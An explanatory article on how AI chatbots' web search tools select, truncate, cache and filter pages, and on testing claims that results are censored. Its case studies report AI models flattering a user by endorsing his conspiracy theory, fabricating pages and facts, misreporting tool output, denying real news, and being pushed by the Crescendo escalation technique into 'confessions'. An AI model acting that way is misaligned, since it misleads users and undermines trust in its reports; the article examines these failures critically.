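# Do AI models get edited or censored search results? How to check the claim against what users see

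## What is being claimed, and what does an AI model receive when it searches?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can search the web before they answer a question. Each runs on an AI model, a program that generates text from patterns in its training data. That data ends at a fixed date. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) explained in an antitrust ruling against Google that a model with data up to October 2024 cannot answer questions about events of 2025, and that retraining it takes weeks or months. Developers therefore connect the model to a search tool, which takes a query from the model and returns a list of web pages with some of their text. Many developers also add a fetch tool, which takes a web address and returns the text of that page. The tool result is what either tool returns to the model before the model writes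 its answer.

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 42% of American adults said they had used a chatbot to look for information, according to NDTV Profit's *Are Users Moving Away From Google?*

Some users believe that AI models' search tools return different content from what a person would find, and that someone has edited or censored it. AI models sometimes generate the same claim about their own tools. The complaint usually starts when an expected page is missing from the answer, or when the answer attributes to a page something the page does not contain. These problems can have several different causes, some of which do not involve the search results.

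### Five claims that sound alike

1. A missing page: the search tool left a page out of the tool result.
2. Altered text: the tool returned the page, but its text differs from the original.
3. An invented search: no search took place, and the model made up the content.
4. An unused page: the tool returned the page, and the model left it out of its answer.
5. A refusal: the model declined to answer.

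Only claims that a page is missing or that text was altered are about edited or censored results. Even these claims leave the cause open. A page can be missing because the search company never stored a copy of it, and text can differ because software cut it short.

AI models are known to invent content. Michael Schechter, a Microsoft executive, testified in the Google case that a model without access to search will still generate a response that seems likely to satisfy the user. Popular Science notes that when the web has little or nothing on a subject, an ordinary results page makes that obvious, whereas a chatbot may still give a confident answer. The same article cites a May 2026 study of AI Overviews, the generated summaries on Google's results pages, in which the cited pages failed to support 11% of results. A user who cannot find a statement on the cited page might suspect that the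 model received a doctored copy, but an error by the model produces the same mismatch.

Refusals are the behaviour people most naturally call censorship, and they are easily confused with edited search results. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a study by the Oversight Board, the quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board gave ten commercial models seven kinds of request for political criticism. Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The board could not determine why, but suggested biases in the training data and the companies' own weighing of legal risk as possible causes. One may well object to these refusals, but they are evidence about what models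 will write, not about whether anyone tampered with search results.

Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025), in *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, make a related distinction between moderating a model's behaviour, through training and general guidelines, and moderating content, through filters and blockers on the finished system. They treat retrieving web pages as another point where a company can act as gatekeeper, so a single answer may be subject to several kinds of control.

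### One query from start to finish

Five parties can affect what a model receives: the model's developer, the search provider, website owners, the application builder (the company or programmer whose product uses the model) and the user. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does with Gemini. People normally use a model through an interface (an app or website), while programs use it through an API, which lets one piece of software use another. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for programmers who use Claude's API, has a worked example showing most of the process.

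In the example, a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, and the model first decides to search. It could have answered without searching. Anthropic lists established facts among the things Claude answers without a search, and recent news, prices and explicit requests to look something up among those that trigger one. The model's developer shapes how readily it searches. The application builder can change this with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) or cap the number of searches, and an organisation's administrator can turn search off.

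Next the model writes its own query, here "claude shannon birth date". The query often differs more from the user's words than it does in this case. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then for "CHS-114 conference 2025". ChatGPT may also add a rough location, which it infers from the user's internet address, and details from its saved memories of earlier conversations. If a vegan in San Francisco asks about nearby restaurants, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Two people who type the same question can therefore trigger different searches, and they may not see the queries.

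The query goes to a search provider, which looks for matches in its index, a stored copy and catalogue of web pages. A page that isn't in the index can't appear in the results, even if a person can easily open it in a browser. Website owners have some control over what gets indexed, because they can turn away a search company's crawler using robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may collect a site's pages. OpenAI tells owners who want their sites to appear in ChatGPT's results to allow its crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and to check that their hosting company doesn't block it.

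The provider then ranks the matches and cuts the list. Google has a separate system for this, FastSearch. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, FastSearch retrieves fewer documents than Google Search and ranks them with a particular set of signals, which makes it faster but produces lower-quality results than the fully ranked ones people see. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of Search, agreed under oath that the Gemini app relies on a subset of Google's ranking, according to a trial exhibit that the U.S. Department of Justice published.

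Application builders can narrow the list further with a domain filter, a list of websites that the search must include or leave out. Claude's API accepts either kind of list, and an organisation's administrator can impose restrictions too. If a builder blocks a newspaper's website, the newspaper's pages will be missing from the tool result because of the builder's choice, not the search provider's or the model developer's, and the product's users may never learn of it.

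The provider usually sends back an extract from each page. Resoneo (2026), a French consultancy in search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of getting websites to rank higher, compared 534 pages that ChatGPT had cited with the extracts in OpenAI's own index. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows*, the extracts broke off just after 200 characters and usually came from the top of the page. The main heading typically took up about 50 of those characters, which left a sentence or two of the article. To get more, a system has to open the page. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, described this process in the Google case, saying that the search returns the first ten links and the software then reads all ten.

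The extracts, and any pages the system has opened, now go into the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. With the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every search result goes in. In newer versions, Claude can first write and run a short program that filters the results, and only what the program selects reaches the context window. Anthropic presents this as a way to save on processing. It also means that the model can answer without a page that the search provider returned intact, because the model's own code filtered the page out.

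Finally, the model writes its answer, which in the Shannon example gives the date and place of birth and cites Wikipedia with a quotation of at most 150 characters. The interface then shows the user a list of sources, which may differ from those the model cited. For instance, ChatGPT's Sources panel lists the cited pages and "other relevant links".

A single search produces several lists of sources, or source layers: the pages returned, the pages read, the pages cited and the pages displayed. A user who sees only the displayed sources cannot tell whether an absent page was returned but dropped later or was never returned at all. Programmers who use Claude's API can also see the query and the address and title of each result, but the text of the results is encrypted, so they cannot simply compare it with the original page.

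The API response also distinguishes a search that runs properly but matches nothing, which returns an empty list, from one that fails because the service is overloaded or the query is too long, which returns an error code. If the model tells the user only that it found nothing, the user can't tell which happened.

### What "the user's results" can mean

User-visible results can mean the results page of a public search engine, such as Google, or the sources that a chatbot displays with its answer. The chatbot's displayed sources come from the same search as the tool result, so comparing them can help show how the model and the interface selected pages. Google's results page comes from a separate search, usually with a different query and often on a different index.

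A small experiment from 2025 shows how misleading the comparison with Google can be. Two SEO practitioners put made-up terms on web pages that Google had indexed, then asked chatbots about them. According to PPC Land, the paid version of ChatGPT described both terms, while the free version and Claude 4 Sonnet found neither. Perplexity, an AI search engine, found the page about "NexorbalOptimization" but missed the other. Nobody has a motive to suppress a made-up word, but if the pages had carried allegations against a politician, the same results would have looked like selective censorship. The test covered only two terms, but it shows that a chatbot can miss a page indexed by Google for reasons other than censorship. *Is ChatGPT Really Powered by Google?*, a larger study by Ahrefs, found that most of the pages ChatGPT selects are absent from Google's results for the same queries.

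Even with Gemini, where the index is Google's own, the comparison is loose, because FastSearch ranks fewer documents in a different way.

### Which assistant searches which index

A fair comparison therefore depends on knowing whose index the assistant uses, and some companies are more open about this than others. Google's and Microsoft's arrangements came out in court, while Anthropic's became public through its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle its customers' data. In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, noticed that Anthropic had added Brave Search to the list. He asked Claude to search for pelican facts, and the ten sources it showed exactly matched Brave's own results for the query Claude had written. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors*, a third-party tracker, still listed Brave in June 2026, along with a second company,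 TurboPuffer. For Perplexity, the main source is a report by The Information, relayed in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025), that Perplexity and ChatGPT both used Google results scraped, or automatically copied, by a firm named SerpApi.

| Assistant | Source of its search results | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google's index, through FastSearch | Firmly: court finding and sworn testimony, 2025 |
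| Microsoft Copilot | Bing | Firmly: sworn testimony, 2025 |
| Meta AI | Google, through a search API | Firmly for 2025: finding of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia |
| Claude | Brave Search, with TurboPuffer also listed | Fairly firmly: Anthropic's supplier list and Willison's match in 2025; a third-party copy of the list in 2026 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own index, Bing, and Google results scraped by other firms | Own index and Bing: OpenAI's own statements. Scraped Google results: press reports and outsiders' measurements |
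| Grok | Posts on X and web pages | xAI's own description, which Çetin and colleagues quote; it names no search provider |
| Perplexity | Google results scraped by SerpApi, at least in part | Weakly: press report, 2025 |

ChatGPT's search sources are the hardest to identify. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in 2024, an OpenAI vice president told users that Bing was one of several search engines behind it (Fortune, 2024), but the company did not name the others. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later testified that poor quality from outside providers had led OpenAI to build its own index, and that in 2025 it had not yet reached its goal of answering 80% of queries from that index. OpenAI's current help page *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that Bing receives queries from business and university accounts, that healthcare accounts do not use Bing, and that some restricted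 accounts may get stored results instead of a live search.

From late May 2026 until around 21 July, the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser included a tag, hidden in the interface, that named the system behind each search result. Resoneo collected 1,249 answers and found four values: "labrador", which it identifies as OpenAI's own index, and three names for outside channels. On free accounts, most results came from OpenAI's index. On paid accounts in the slower "thinking" mode, about 75% of some 16,400 results came from scraped Google pages and about 24% from OpenAI's index. Resoneo sells advice to website owners, and OpenAI has documented none of these channels, so the percentages are an outsider's estimate for one month. Rudzki's *ChatGPT built its own search index* describes a separate test that supports the finding about Google. A colleague at Peec AI, a company that sells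 monitoring of AI search, picked a website with no search traffic and asked only ChatGPT about it on certain days. Google's statistics for the site showed a jump on those days.

ChatGPT can even get the same page from different suppliers for different users. In *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources*, Suganthan Mohanadasan compared notes with another user and found that, in the same week, the same page had reached one of them through Bing and the other through a channel tagged "bright". In June he had described OpenAI's index as something like a licensed tier for established publishers, which would have excluded small websites. Then a reader in Italy with a free account sent him records in which small Italian sites came through that index. Mohanadasan repeated his tests, withdrew the claim on 14 July, and now advises people to check with several accounts.

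## How much is the model's own word worth?

Mohanadasan could correct his mistake because he had the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to people's browsers. Most people who suspect a search tool don't have such data, so they ask the model what happened. Many claims about censored results start with a model's reply that its own tool is deceiving it.

### What a model can and cannot report

A model can report the text in its context window. If a search tool has returned ten web addresses, the model can usually copy them out, and anyone with a log of the exchange can check the copy.

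A model has no view of what happened before the text it is sent arrived. Ghideon, a member of the discussion site scienceforums.net, demonstrated how little information a model has in *Summoning the Genie of Consciousness from the AI Bottle*, a thread from August 2025. Ghideon ran an open model, Llama 3.1, on a laptop and told it the name "Ghideon", and the model greeted Ghideon in reply. Ghideon then asked for something interesting about the name but sent only the new question, and the model answered that it didn't know the name. Chatbots seem to remember because their software sends the whole conversation to the model again with each message. Ghideon also explained that search results reach the model in the same way.

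A model cannot observe who filtered its results, or why. If a newspaper article is missing from the tool result and the result has no notice about it, the context window looks the same whether the search provider never indexed the article or a court ordered its removal. A model will often give a reason if a user asks for one, but the reason is a guess.

A model can also misreport the text it receives. In *57 Is Actually 15*, Seuros describes connecting a model to a calculator that returned 57 for 10 + 5. The model reported 15, which is the correct sum but a false answer for a user who wanted to know what the calculator had returned. Seuros calls this the default behaviour of language models, but one developer's test can't establish that. The test does show that a page could reach a model intact and still be changed in the model's answer if its content conflicts with the training data.

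Models also make things up. Zvi's blog post *o3 Is a Lying Liar* quotes Peter Wildeford, who counted three occasions in about ten hours when OpenAI's o3 model invented clearly false facts, including one in an email it was drafting for him. A model's report that "I opened the page and the paragraph was gone" can be made up in the same way.

Researchers at Anthropic have tested ways of making models more honest, and got the best results from extra training on anti-deception data and from prompts that encourage honesty. They define an honest model as one that is truthful "to the best of its own knowledge". Such a model would have to answer that it didn't know if asked who had filtered its search results.

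### The Gemini browsing case

In late July 2025, Prajna posted *AI's Tools Lying to it. What are the implications?* on scienceforums.net, reporting that Google's Gemini had given him false details about a website. He had first asked Gemini whether its browsing tool was working, and it had confidently answered yes. After a long session looking for the cause, he and Gemini concluded that the tool no longer reached the live web and was simulating it.

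Prajna's working theory was that a hidden backup program took over when the real tool failed. The program would look for the page in Gemini's training data and fabricate a version if it found a match. Otherwise, it would return a stock message about logins, paywalls or robots.txt. It also seemed to him to pick up hints from the conversation. He wondered whether Google was hiding a broken tool to protect its reputation.

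A simpler explanation is that the tool returned nothing and Gemini made up the page itself. It could have done this without the supposed program, because it already had the program's two sources, Gemini's training data and the conversation.

Prajna pasted other members' comments into Gemini and posted its replies. The replies turned almost anything he pasted into support for the theory, as these examples from the thread show.

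| What a forum member wrote | How Gemini described it | Explanation Gemini offered |
|---|---|---|
| Google now sends British users to google.com, and searches are slow | "powerful, direct corroboration" | Either a botched reorganisation at Google or a deliberate chokepoint for filtering information |
| The Financial Times reports that Google is catching up in AI | "a game-changer" | Google is pooling the world's searches to train its models, and the browsing tool broke in the process |
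| Chatbots use an appalling amount of electricity | "pure gold" | Google is hiding the cost of failed page visits |
| Misuse of the Black-Scholes equation, a formula for pricing financial options, caused the 2008 crash | "a massive validation" | Google teams chasing conflicting targets produced the deception without anyone planning it |

These explanations differ on the central question of whether anyone meant to deceive. Gemini called the training theory the strongest so far, then added that Google had still built a chokepoint "that could be used for control". Gemini treated criticism the same way. The electricity complaint came from exchemist, a member who had said he would have nothing to do with chatbots, and Gemini told Prajna that he was "co-authoring the introduction to our final report".

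The comment about google.com was based on the mistaken belief that typing the address sends users to a headquarters in the United States. A member called Sensei pointed out on the thread's second page that the internet's naming system decides which server answers. Sensei looked up the address through three naming services and got servers in Israel, the Czech Republic and Sensei's own area. Gemini had based several explanations on the mistake without correcting it. Even studiot, the member who had supplied the comments about google.com and Black-Scholes, warned that Gemini seemed to be reinforcing the conspiracy explanations. He recommended differential diagnosis, the medical practice of considering all the possible causes of a symptom before picking the best fit.

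Server logs could have tested part of the theory. A colleague of Prajna's had access to the logs for the test website, which would have recorded any visit by Gemini's tool. According to Gemini, the logs would also distinguish "catastrophic incompetence" from "calculated control", but a visitor log can't show why a visit didn't happen. The discussion ran from about 26 July until at least 30 July, and the thread's last page ends with no logs posted. Sensei had asked ChatGPT to open a page on Sensei's own server and had seen the visit in the log.

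Prajna took some precautions. He challenged Gemini's answers, published his chat logs and admitted that he was probably "barking up the wrong tree". But the way he carried the investigation between sessions made it hard for a new session to disagree. At the end of one session, Gemini wrote an opening message for the next, telling it to treat a pasted summary as its memory and to prove that it had done so by restating the findings about a "perfect deception engine". Gemini recommended using the version of the summary called "The Conspiracy Thriller". A session that began this way and then described a deception engine was repeating its instructions. When Prajna lost access to Google's AI Studio, he moved to ChatGPT, ran some tests with it and gave it the Gemini logs. ChatGPT then wrote a report supporting the investigation, but the report was hardly independent because ChatGPT had already read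 those logs.

In August, Prajna changed his account. He now thought the tool was returning either an old stored copy or nothing, and that when it returned nothing, the model invented the page. This is much more plausible, but he reached it by questioning the chatbots, so it rests on the same kind of evidence as the theory it replaced.

The claim later became outright censorship. In *An Experimental Report*, Prajna wrote that something "actively edited" Gemini's search results after retrieval and before Gemini received them. As evidence, he compared the results he saw with those Gemini reported receiving. That comparison leaves out the tool result itself, so Gemini could have misreported an unedited list. Its search could also have returned different pages from his because a model's query and index differ from a user's.

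The same discussion included a small test of how much a long conversation can affect an answer. Ghideon had written a prompt asking for one sentence, in the voice of someone mistaken, arguing that AI models are conscious. Prajna gave it to his long-running Gemini session and to a new one. The long-running session produced the sentence, while the new one produced several balanced paragraphs instead. Each session had only one attempt, so the difference could be chance. Still, if a user discusses lying tools with a model for days and then gets the answer that its own tools are lying, it is worth asking again in a new conversation.

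None of this is evidence about Google's systems. Gemini gave false details, so something probably went wrong with its browsing, but nobody in the thread established what.

### Genuine news that Gemini called fake

Prajna's Gemini accepted nearly everything its user presented. But the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could not persuade a later version, Gemini 3, that the year was 2025 when he tried it on 17 November 2025, a day before Google released it. He wrote that the model "refused to believe me" in a post on X, quoted in part in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*.

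According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), Gemini 3's training data ran only through 2024. When Karpathy showed it genuine news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, it replied that they were fabricated, accused him of trying to trick it and listed what it called signs of AI manipulation.

Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the search tool, so Gemini 3's accusations were about material a user had supplied, not search results. Once he switched search on, it found the day's headlines, accepted the date and apologised. It wrote, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now," according to *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, BusinessGhana's repost of a TechCrunch report.

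When a model says a screenshot is fake, the specific flaws it lists are little reason to believe it. Gemini 3 listed supposed signs of manipulation in screenshots that were real. Such a list may persuade a user who would ignore a simple statement that the image is fake, because it sounds as if someone has examined the image.

Switching search on does not always end the suspicion. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a 2026 blog post, describes Gemini's habit of treating the present as an elaborate hypothetical. Asked who leads the Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but the reasoning displayed before the answer was full of confusion about whether the scenario was real. One commenter guessed that this was a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. Nobody in the discussion tested the idea.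 Willison reproduced related reasoning from December 2025, in which Gemini wrote "If the user is testing me, I need to crush this" while reviewing another model's comments on its code.

Both are anecdotes, so they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest caution in reading a line such as "these search results may be simulated" in a model's displayed reasoning. The line could be true, because developers sometimes give models simulated results in evaluations. But Gemini has generated similar suspicions about ordinary news that was more recent than its training data.

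### Denials of the capture of Maduro

On the morning of 3 January 2026, hours after American forces had captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, why the United States had done it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces part of the report. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed the user's "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, relays that Perplexity also failed, while Claude and Gemini did not.

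Perplexity's answer to Wired was worse in one respect, because it claimed that "credible reporting or official records" did not support the premise of the question. A user who had read the news in a newspaper could easily conclude that somebody had removed it from Perplexity's results.

Wired attributed the errors to the age of the training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that the center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center concluded that the system is inconsistent about when it searches. More reports had appeared by then, which might have helped, but Claude and Google's assistant had handled the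 question on the first morning.

Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, gave a different explanation for its error. He told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that the system therefore used less computing power on the answer, which could have left it relying on old data.

The Tow Center argued that denials like these may persuade users that someone has manipulated them, and called the failure to search a product defect. Neither explanation involves anyone removing news from search results. When an assistant says that no reports exist, readers can start by checking whether it ran a search.

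### Confessions

Some users question a model until it admits to censorship. Schierling, in *Why I Left My Platform*, describes doing this with Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity in February and March 2026. He used a technique called Crescendo, in which the questions gradually escalate until the model gives answers that its training would otherwise prevent. His claims are mainly about censored training data, but people use the same approach to ask about search tools.

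One question was whether the companies that own the models care more about health and safety or about money. It included the premise that, if the answer was money, the model was by definition a "shill", and ended with "Answer accordingly". Gemini, Claude and Perplexity gave nearly identical replies, all including "Shill". Grok at first declined to choose, then agreed after further argument. ChatGPT refused.

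Schierling presents such answers as admissions, but he had supplied the word "shill" and its definition and asked the models to choose between two options. Their agreement shows how they respond to that question. He also argues that his results are reproducible. They may well be, but five models giving similar answers to the same leading questions are not five independent pieces of evidence. When ChatGPT did not concede a later question, he called its reply "confession without confession", a reading under which no answer could have counted against him.

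In his plainer and most informative questions, Schierling asked each model whether it knew if its data was censored and whether it had any way to recognise the extent of the censorship. All five answered no to both. Schierling finds this damning, and it is a fair criticism of systems that answer medical questions with confidence. The answers also undermine the confessions, because a model that can't tell whether its data is censored has no basis for saying that it is.

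Critics told Schierling that he was seeing hallucination and sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. He replied that they hadn't read his work, which he says deals with both objections at length. A member of scienceforums.net asked Prajna whether Gemini's training might make it agree with him to keep him engaged. Prajna answered that it "absolutely" did, but he believed his method of questioning had overcome the bias. In both cases, the only sign of success was that the model's answers began to match what the questioner expected.

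*You Can't Make This Up*, a post on Google's developer forum, puts the argument in legal terms. The writer accuses a Google AI of connecting his real name to his nickname and secretly searching for information about him, and says it then confessed. He cites a Munich court as having held that Google is the author and publisher of its AI's output, and concludes that the system has "testified against itself". Even if he describes the ruling correctly, Google can be responsible for a false statement, just as a newspaper can.

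### When a model's report is worth checking

These reports still have some value because the model receives the tool result and the user usually doesn't, so a report from the model may be the first sign that something is wrong. A page may break off mid-sentence, the text may belong to a different article from the one in the title, or the tool may have returned an error. When Prajna kept pressing the chatbots about pages they had failed to open, they eventually reported a server error, usually code 500, even for simple pages that should not have caused one. The chatbots could have invented this too, but an error code, unlike a theory about Google's motives, can be checked against a log.

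Such a report is a reason to check. Asking "Are they censoring you?" encourages the model to make up an explanation. It is more useful to ask about the text in the context window, because the user can compare the answers with a log or a live page. These questions work best in a new conversation that contains no theory about the cause. The search has to run again there, because a new conversation does not normally contain the old tool results. It also helps to ask the original session the same questions before discussing any explanation with it.

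1. **Did you use a search or fetch tool for this answer?** The model may get this wrong, so compare its reply with any search activity that the interface displays. In Karpathy's case the setting itself would have settled the matter.
2. **What exact queries did you send?** Ask for every query, with its original wording and spelling. Willison could match Claude's sources to Brave's because he had the query that Claude had written.
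3. **Which addresses came back, in what order, and which pages did you open?** A person can visit each address. One that leads nowhere may be an invention, although pages also move and disappear.
4. **What text did you receive from this address?** Ask for a verbatim copy, including the first and last words, and tell the model not to summarise, correct or complete anything. If the copy stops early, the tool may have returned only an extract.
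5. **Did the tool return an error or an empty list?** Ask for the exact message and code, not just "I found nothing".

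## Why can a search tool return different results when nobody is censoring?

Ordinary settings and limits can remove all or part of a page at almost every step between a user's question and the model's answer. Companies chose them mostly for speed or cost. Each leaves different traces, so a simple check is usually enough to tell them apart.

### No search took place

Live searches take time and computing power, so assistants use automated routing to decide which questions need one. The companies that make them don't disclose how the routing works, according to CJR.

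The choice of API can also affect whether a model searches. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for programmers, explains that search is optional by default in the company's newer Responses API. The specialised search models in its older Chat Completions API always search before they respond.

The language of the question may matter too. The AI Downside's *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web — and Won't Tell You It Didn't* (2026), an anonymous blog post, relays a Reddit user's test in which Gemini searched when asked for the weather in English but not when given the Finnish word for weather, "sää". The post concludes that Google withholds the search tool on some questions. It also cites complaints in Google's help community, reports of the same behaviour in other languages, and a leaked prompt that it says it can't verify. This evidence supports the claim that Gemini sometimes skips a search it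 needs, but Google had published no explanation by late August 2026.

An answer written without a search is often fluent but out of date, and it usually has no sources. Users can check whether a search happened by looking for a record of it. Some chatbots display their search activity, and the APIs provide a more definite record. OpenAI's API response contains a separate item for each search call, and Anthropic's includes a count of searches, which was 1 in the Claude Shannon example.

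### The search used different words

A model may write many queries for one question. According to Anthropic's documentation, a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and comparative research takes ten or more. OpenAI's reasoning models also refine their searches as they read the results, so a later query may depend on what an earlier one returned.

Suppose a user asks whether a minister resigned because of an audit, and the model searches for "minister resignation statement". A newspaper's investigation of the audit may not appear, because it came out before the resignation and doesn't contain the word "resignation". The user then searches Google for "minister audit" and finds the investigation at the top. Both lists are accurate, and they differ because the model and the user entered different queries.

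A single word added to a search query can change the results a lot. One sample query in Anthropic's documentation, "latest quantum computing breakthroughs 2025", includes a year. If a model adds last year's date to a question about this week's news, the search engine will favour old pages, and recent events will seem to be missing.

A user can check whether the query's wording explains a missing page by running the model's exact query in the search engine that the assistant uses. If the page is missing there too, the wording is enough to explain the difference. If the model split the question into several queries, the user has to check each one. This isn't always possible, because OpenAI's record of a search usually but not always includes the queries.

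### A different index or ranking

The index a model searches can depend on which cloud service hosts it. On Microsoft's Azure, OpenAI's models search through Bing, according to Microsoft's *Web search*. Amazon's Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, answers searches from Amazon's own index and stored pages by default, according to AWS's *Web search*. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all call the tool `web_search`. A company that moves its product from one cloud to another could therefore get different pages, even if it changes little else.

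OpenAI's tool also takes some material from outside data feeds rather than an ordinary web index. These feeds cover sports, weather and finance, and the tool labels them "oai-sports", "oai-weather" and "oai-finance". A user won't find those entries on Google's results page.

A page missing from the index won't appear in any search, while a ranking difference affects only some searches. Asking the assistant to search for the page's exact title helps to tell which happened. If the page comes up, it is in the index, and the earlier search ranked it too low or cut off the list of results before reaching it. If it doesn't come up, it is probably not in the index, though a domain filter or a deliberate removal would look the same.

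### Limits on the number and length of results

A page can rank fairly well and still be left out because a search tool limits how much it returns. Many of these limits are set in tokens, the units of text that models process, each about four characters long in English.

OpenAI lets developers choose whether the model gets a low, medium or high amount of search text. For OpenAI's newer reasoning models, a separate budget limits how much text the tool returns during a long run. Developers can lift that limit, but OpenAI recommends doing so only for research that has to inspect many pages and might otherwise stop early. The search part of the context window is still limited to 128,000 tokens, even for models with larger context windows.

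Anthropic lets builders cap the number of searches. Failed searches count towards the cap, so if a builder allows five and two fail because the service is busy, three are left.

Such limits tend to produce uneven coverage. An assistant asked to compare press laws in ten countries might cite good sources for six of them and nothing for the rest. If the missing countries happen to have governments known for censorship, the gap will look suspicious. A user can check this by asking about one missing country in a new conversation. If the sources now appear, the index has them, and the original search probably ran out of space or stopped before reaching that country.

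### Location, language and personal results

OpenAI's and Anthropic's search tools both let developers specify an approximate location, such as a city, country or time zone. If the developer leaves it out, the results may be suited to somewhere else. Someone in London who compares them with Google in a browser may find British newspapers and shops missing from the tool's list. Similarly, if a user asks in Finnish and the model searches in English, the results are likely to leave out most Finnish newspapers.

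The quickest test is to specify both a language and a location in the request, for example by asking the assistant to search in Finnish for results from Helsinki. Programmers can make a cleaner comparison by setting the location directly and leaving the rest of the request unchanged.

Google can also adjust its results to a person's past activity, so someone who regularly visits a small website may see it higher in the results than a stranger would. Repeating the search in a private browser window, without signing in, removes most of this personalization. If the website then drops down the list or disappears, the user's own results were the unusual ones. Even in a private window, the search engine can still infer the user's location from their internet address.

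### Dynamic filtering: pages that the search returned and the model never read

Version `web_search_20260209` of Anthropic's search tool introduced what Anthropic calls dynamic filtering, which lets Claude use a short program to filter its search results. The program runs the search itself, and Claude reads only the program's output.

One of Anthropic's sample requests is to find the current share prices of Apple and Google and calculate which has the better price-to-earnings ratio. If Claude writes a program for this task that keeps only passages containing "P/E", a page that spells out "price-to-earnings" might be dropped before Claude reads any of it. Claude has to decide what to keep before seeing the results because the program runs the search, but it can write another program after reading the first one's output.

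The feature works with Claude 4.6 and later models and with Claude Mythos Preview, and is the default in newer versions of the tool. According to Anthropic, Google's managed service for Claude and deployments that Microsoft hosts on Azure support only the basic tool, which lacks the feature. The same Claude model, given the same question, may therefore filter its results on one cloud and read all of them on another.

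Dynamic filtering makes the list of returned pages a poor guide to what Claude read. By default, the API response still includes every search result, with a label identifying the program that requested it. A tester who finds the missing page on this list could wrongly conclude that Claude read it and ignored it. Version `web_search_20260318` lets the application builder leave these results out of the response. If the builder does so, a tester could wrongly conclude that the search never returned the page.

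You can check for filtering by setting `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]`. Claude then calls the search without a program, and all the results enter the context window. If the missing page appears in the answers with this setting but keeps disappearing under the default, filtering is the likely cause. Each setting needs more than one attempt, because the search runs again each time and may return different pages.

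A model's filter can be one-sided. If a user asks for evidence that a drug works, and the program keeps only passages containing "effective", it may drop studies that found harm. This could be called a kind of censorship, since the model chooses what it will read, but it isn't evidence that the search provider removed anything. The fault is in the model's choice of what is relevant, and changing the question or turning off the filter can fix it.

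Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that the fetch tool has had the same feature since version `web_fetch_20260209`. Here the program can select parts of a single page, so Claude may not see every paragraph of an article even though the tool retrieved all of it.

### A stored copy older than the live page

Tools keep copies of web pages because they can read a stored copy faster than the original. The text is genuine, but it may be hours or months old. The main tools differ in when they use these copies.

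| Tool | Which copy it uses | How to test for an old copy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's search tool (API) | Live access by default; stored copies only if the builder turns live access off | Check that `external_web_access` is not set to false |
| ChatGPT with offline search | OpenAI's stored copies only | Repeat the question on an account with live search |
| Google's URL context | Stored copy first; live page if there is no stored copy | Add a meaningless ending to the address, which may make it count as a new page |
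| Anthropic's fetch tool (API) | May use a stored copy | Set `use_cache` to false |

Live access lets OpenAI's tool fetch live content, but a search can still return an extract that OpenAI saved earlier, like those Resoneo found in the company's index. Some of what the model reads may therefore be out of date.

Some ChatGPT users have no live search. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting for certain business, education, healthcare and government accounts that limits ChatGPT to pages OpenAI has already stored. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any particular page by a given time. The results may not include the date of the stored copy, and ChatGPT may not show that the setting is on. Administrators can apply the setting to selected staff, so two colleagues could ask the same question and get different versions of a page. OpenAI warns against using offline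 search as evidence of what a page contained at a particular moment.

Google's URL context tool gives Gemini the content of web addresses that a user or programmer supplies. PPC Land's *Google URL context tool now supports PDF analysis and scaled production use* quotes Google's documentation as saying that the tool first checks an index of stored pages and "automatically falls back to do a live fetch" if the page isn't there. The live fetch therefore helps with new pages, but not with a page that Google stored last week and the publisher corrected this morning. Google Cloud's *URL context* warns that the index may be out of date.

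Dejan, an SEO agency, gives a different account, claiming that Gemini can't see a page until Google has indexed it. The two accounts may both be right, because Google's documentation covers the API tool while Dejan is writing about the Gemini assistant and Google's AI Mode. *Key Findings for Gemini’s URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, from the independent project Agent Ecosystem Testing, reports that three requests for the same YouTube address returned 1,288, 1,291 and 1,570 tokens. It suggests that the third result, which was about 22% longer, might have been a live copy. Three requests can't establish that, but they show that the same address can return different amounts of text.

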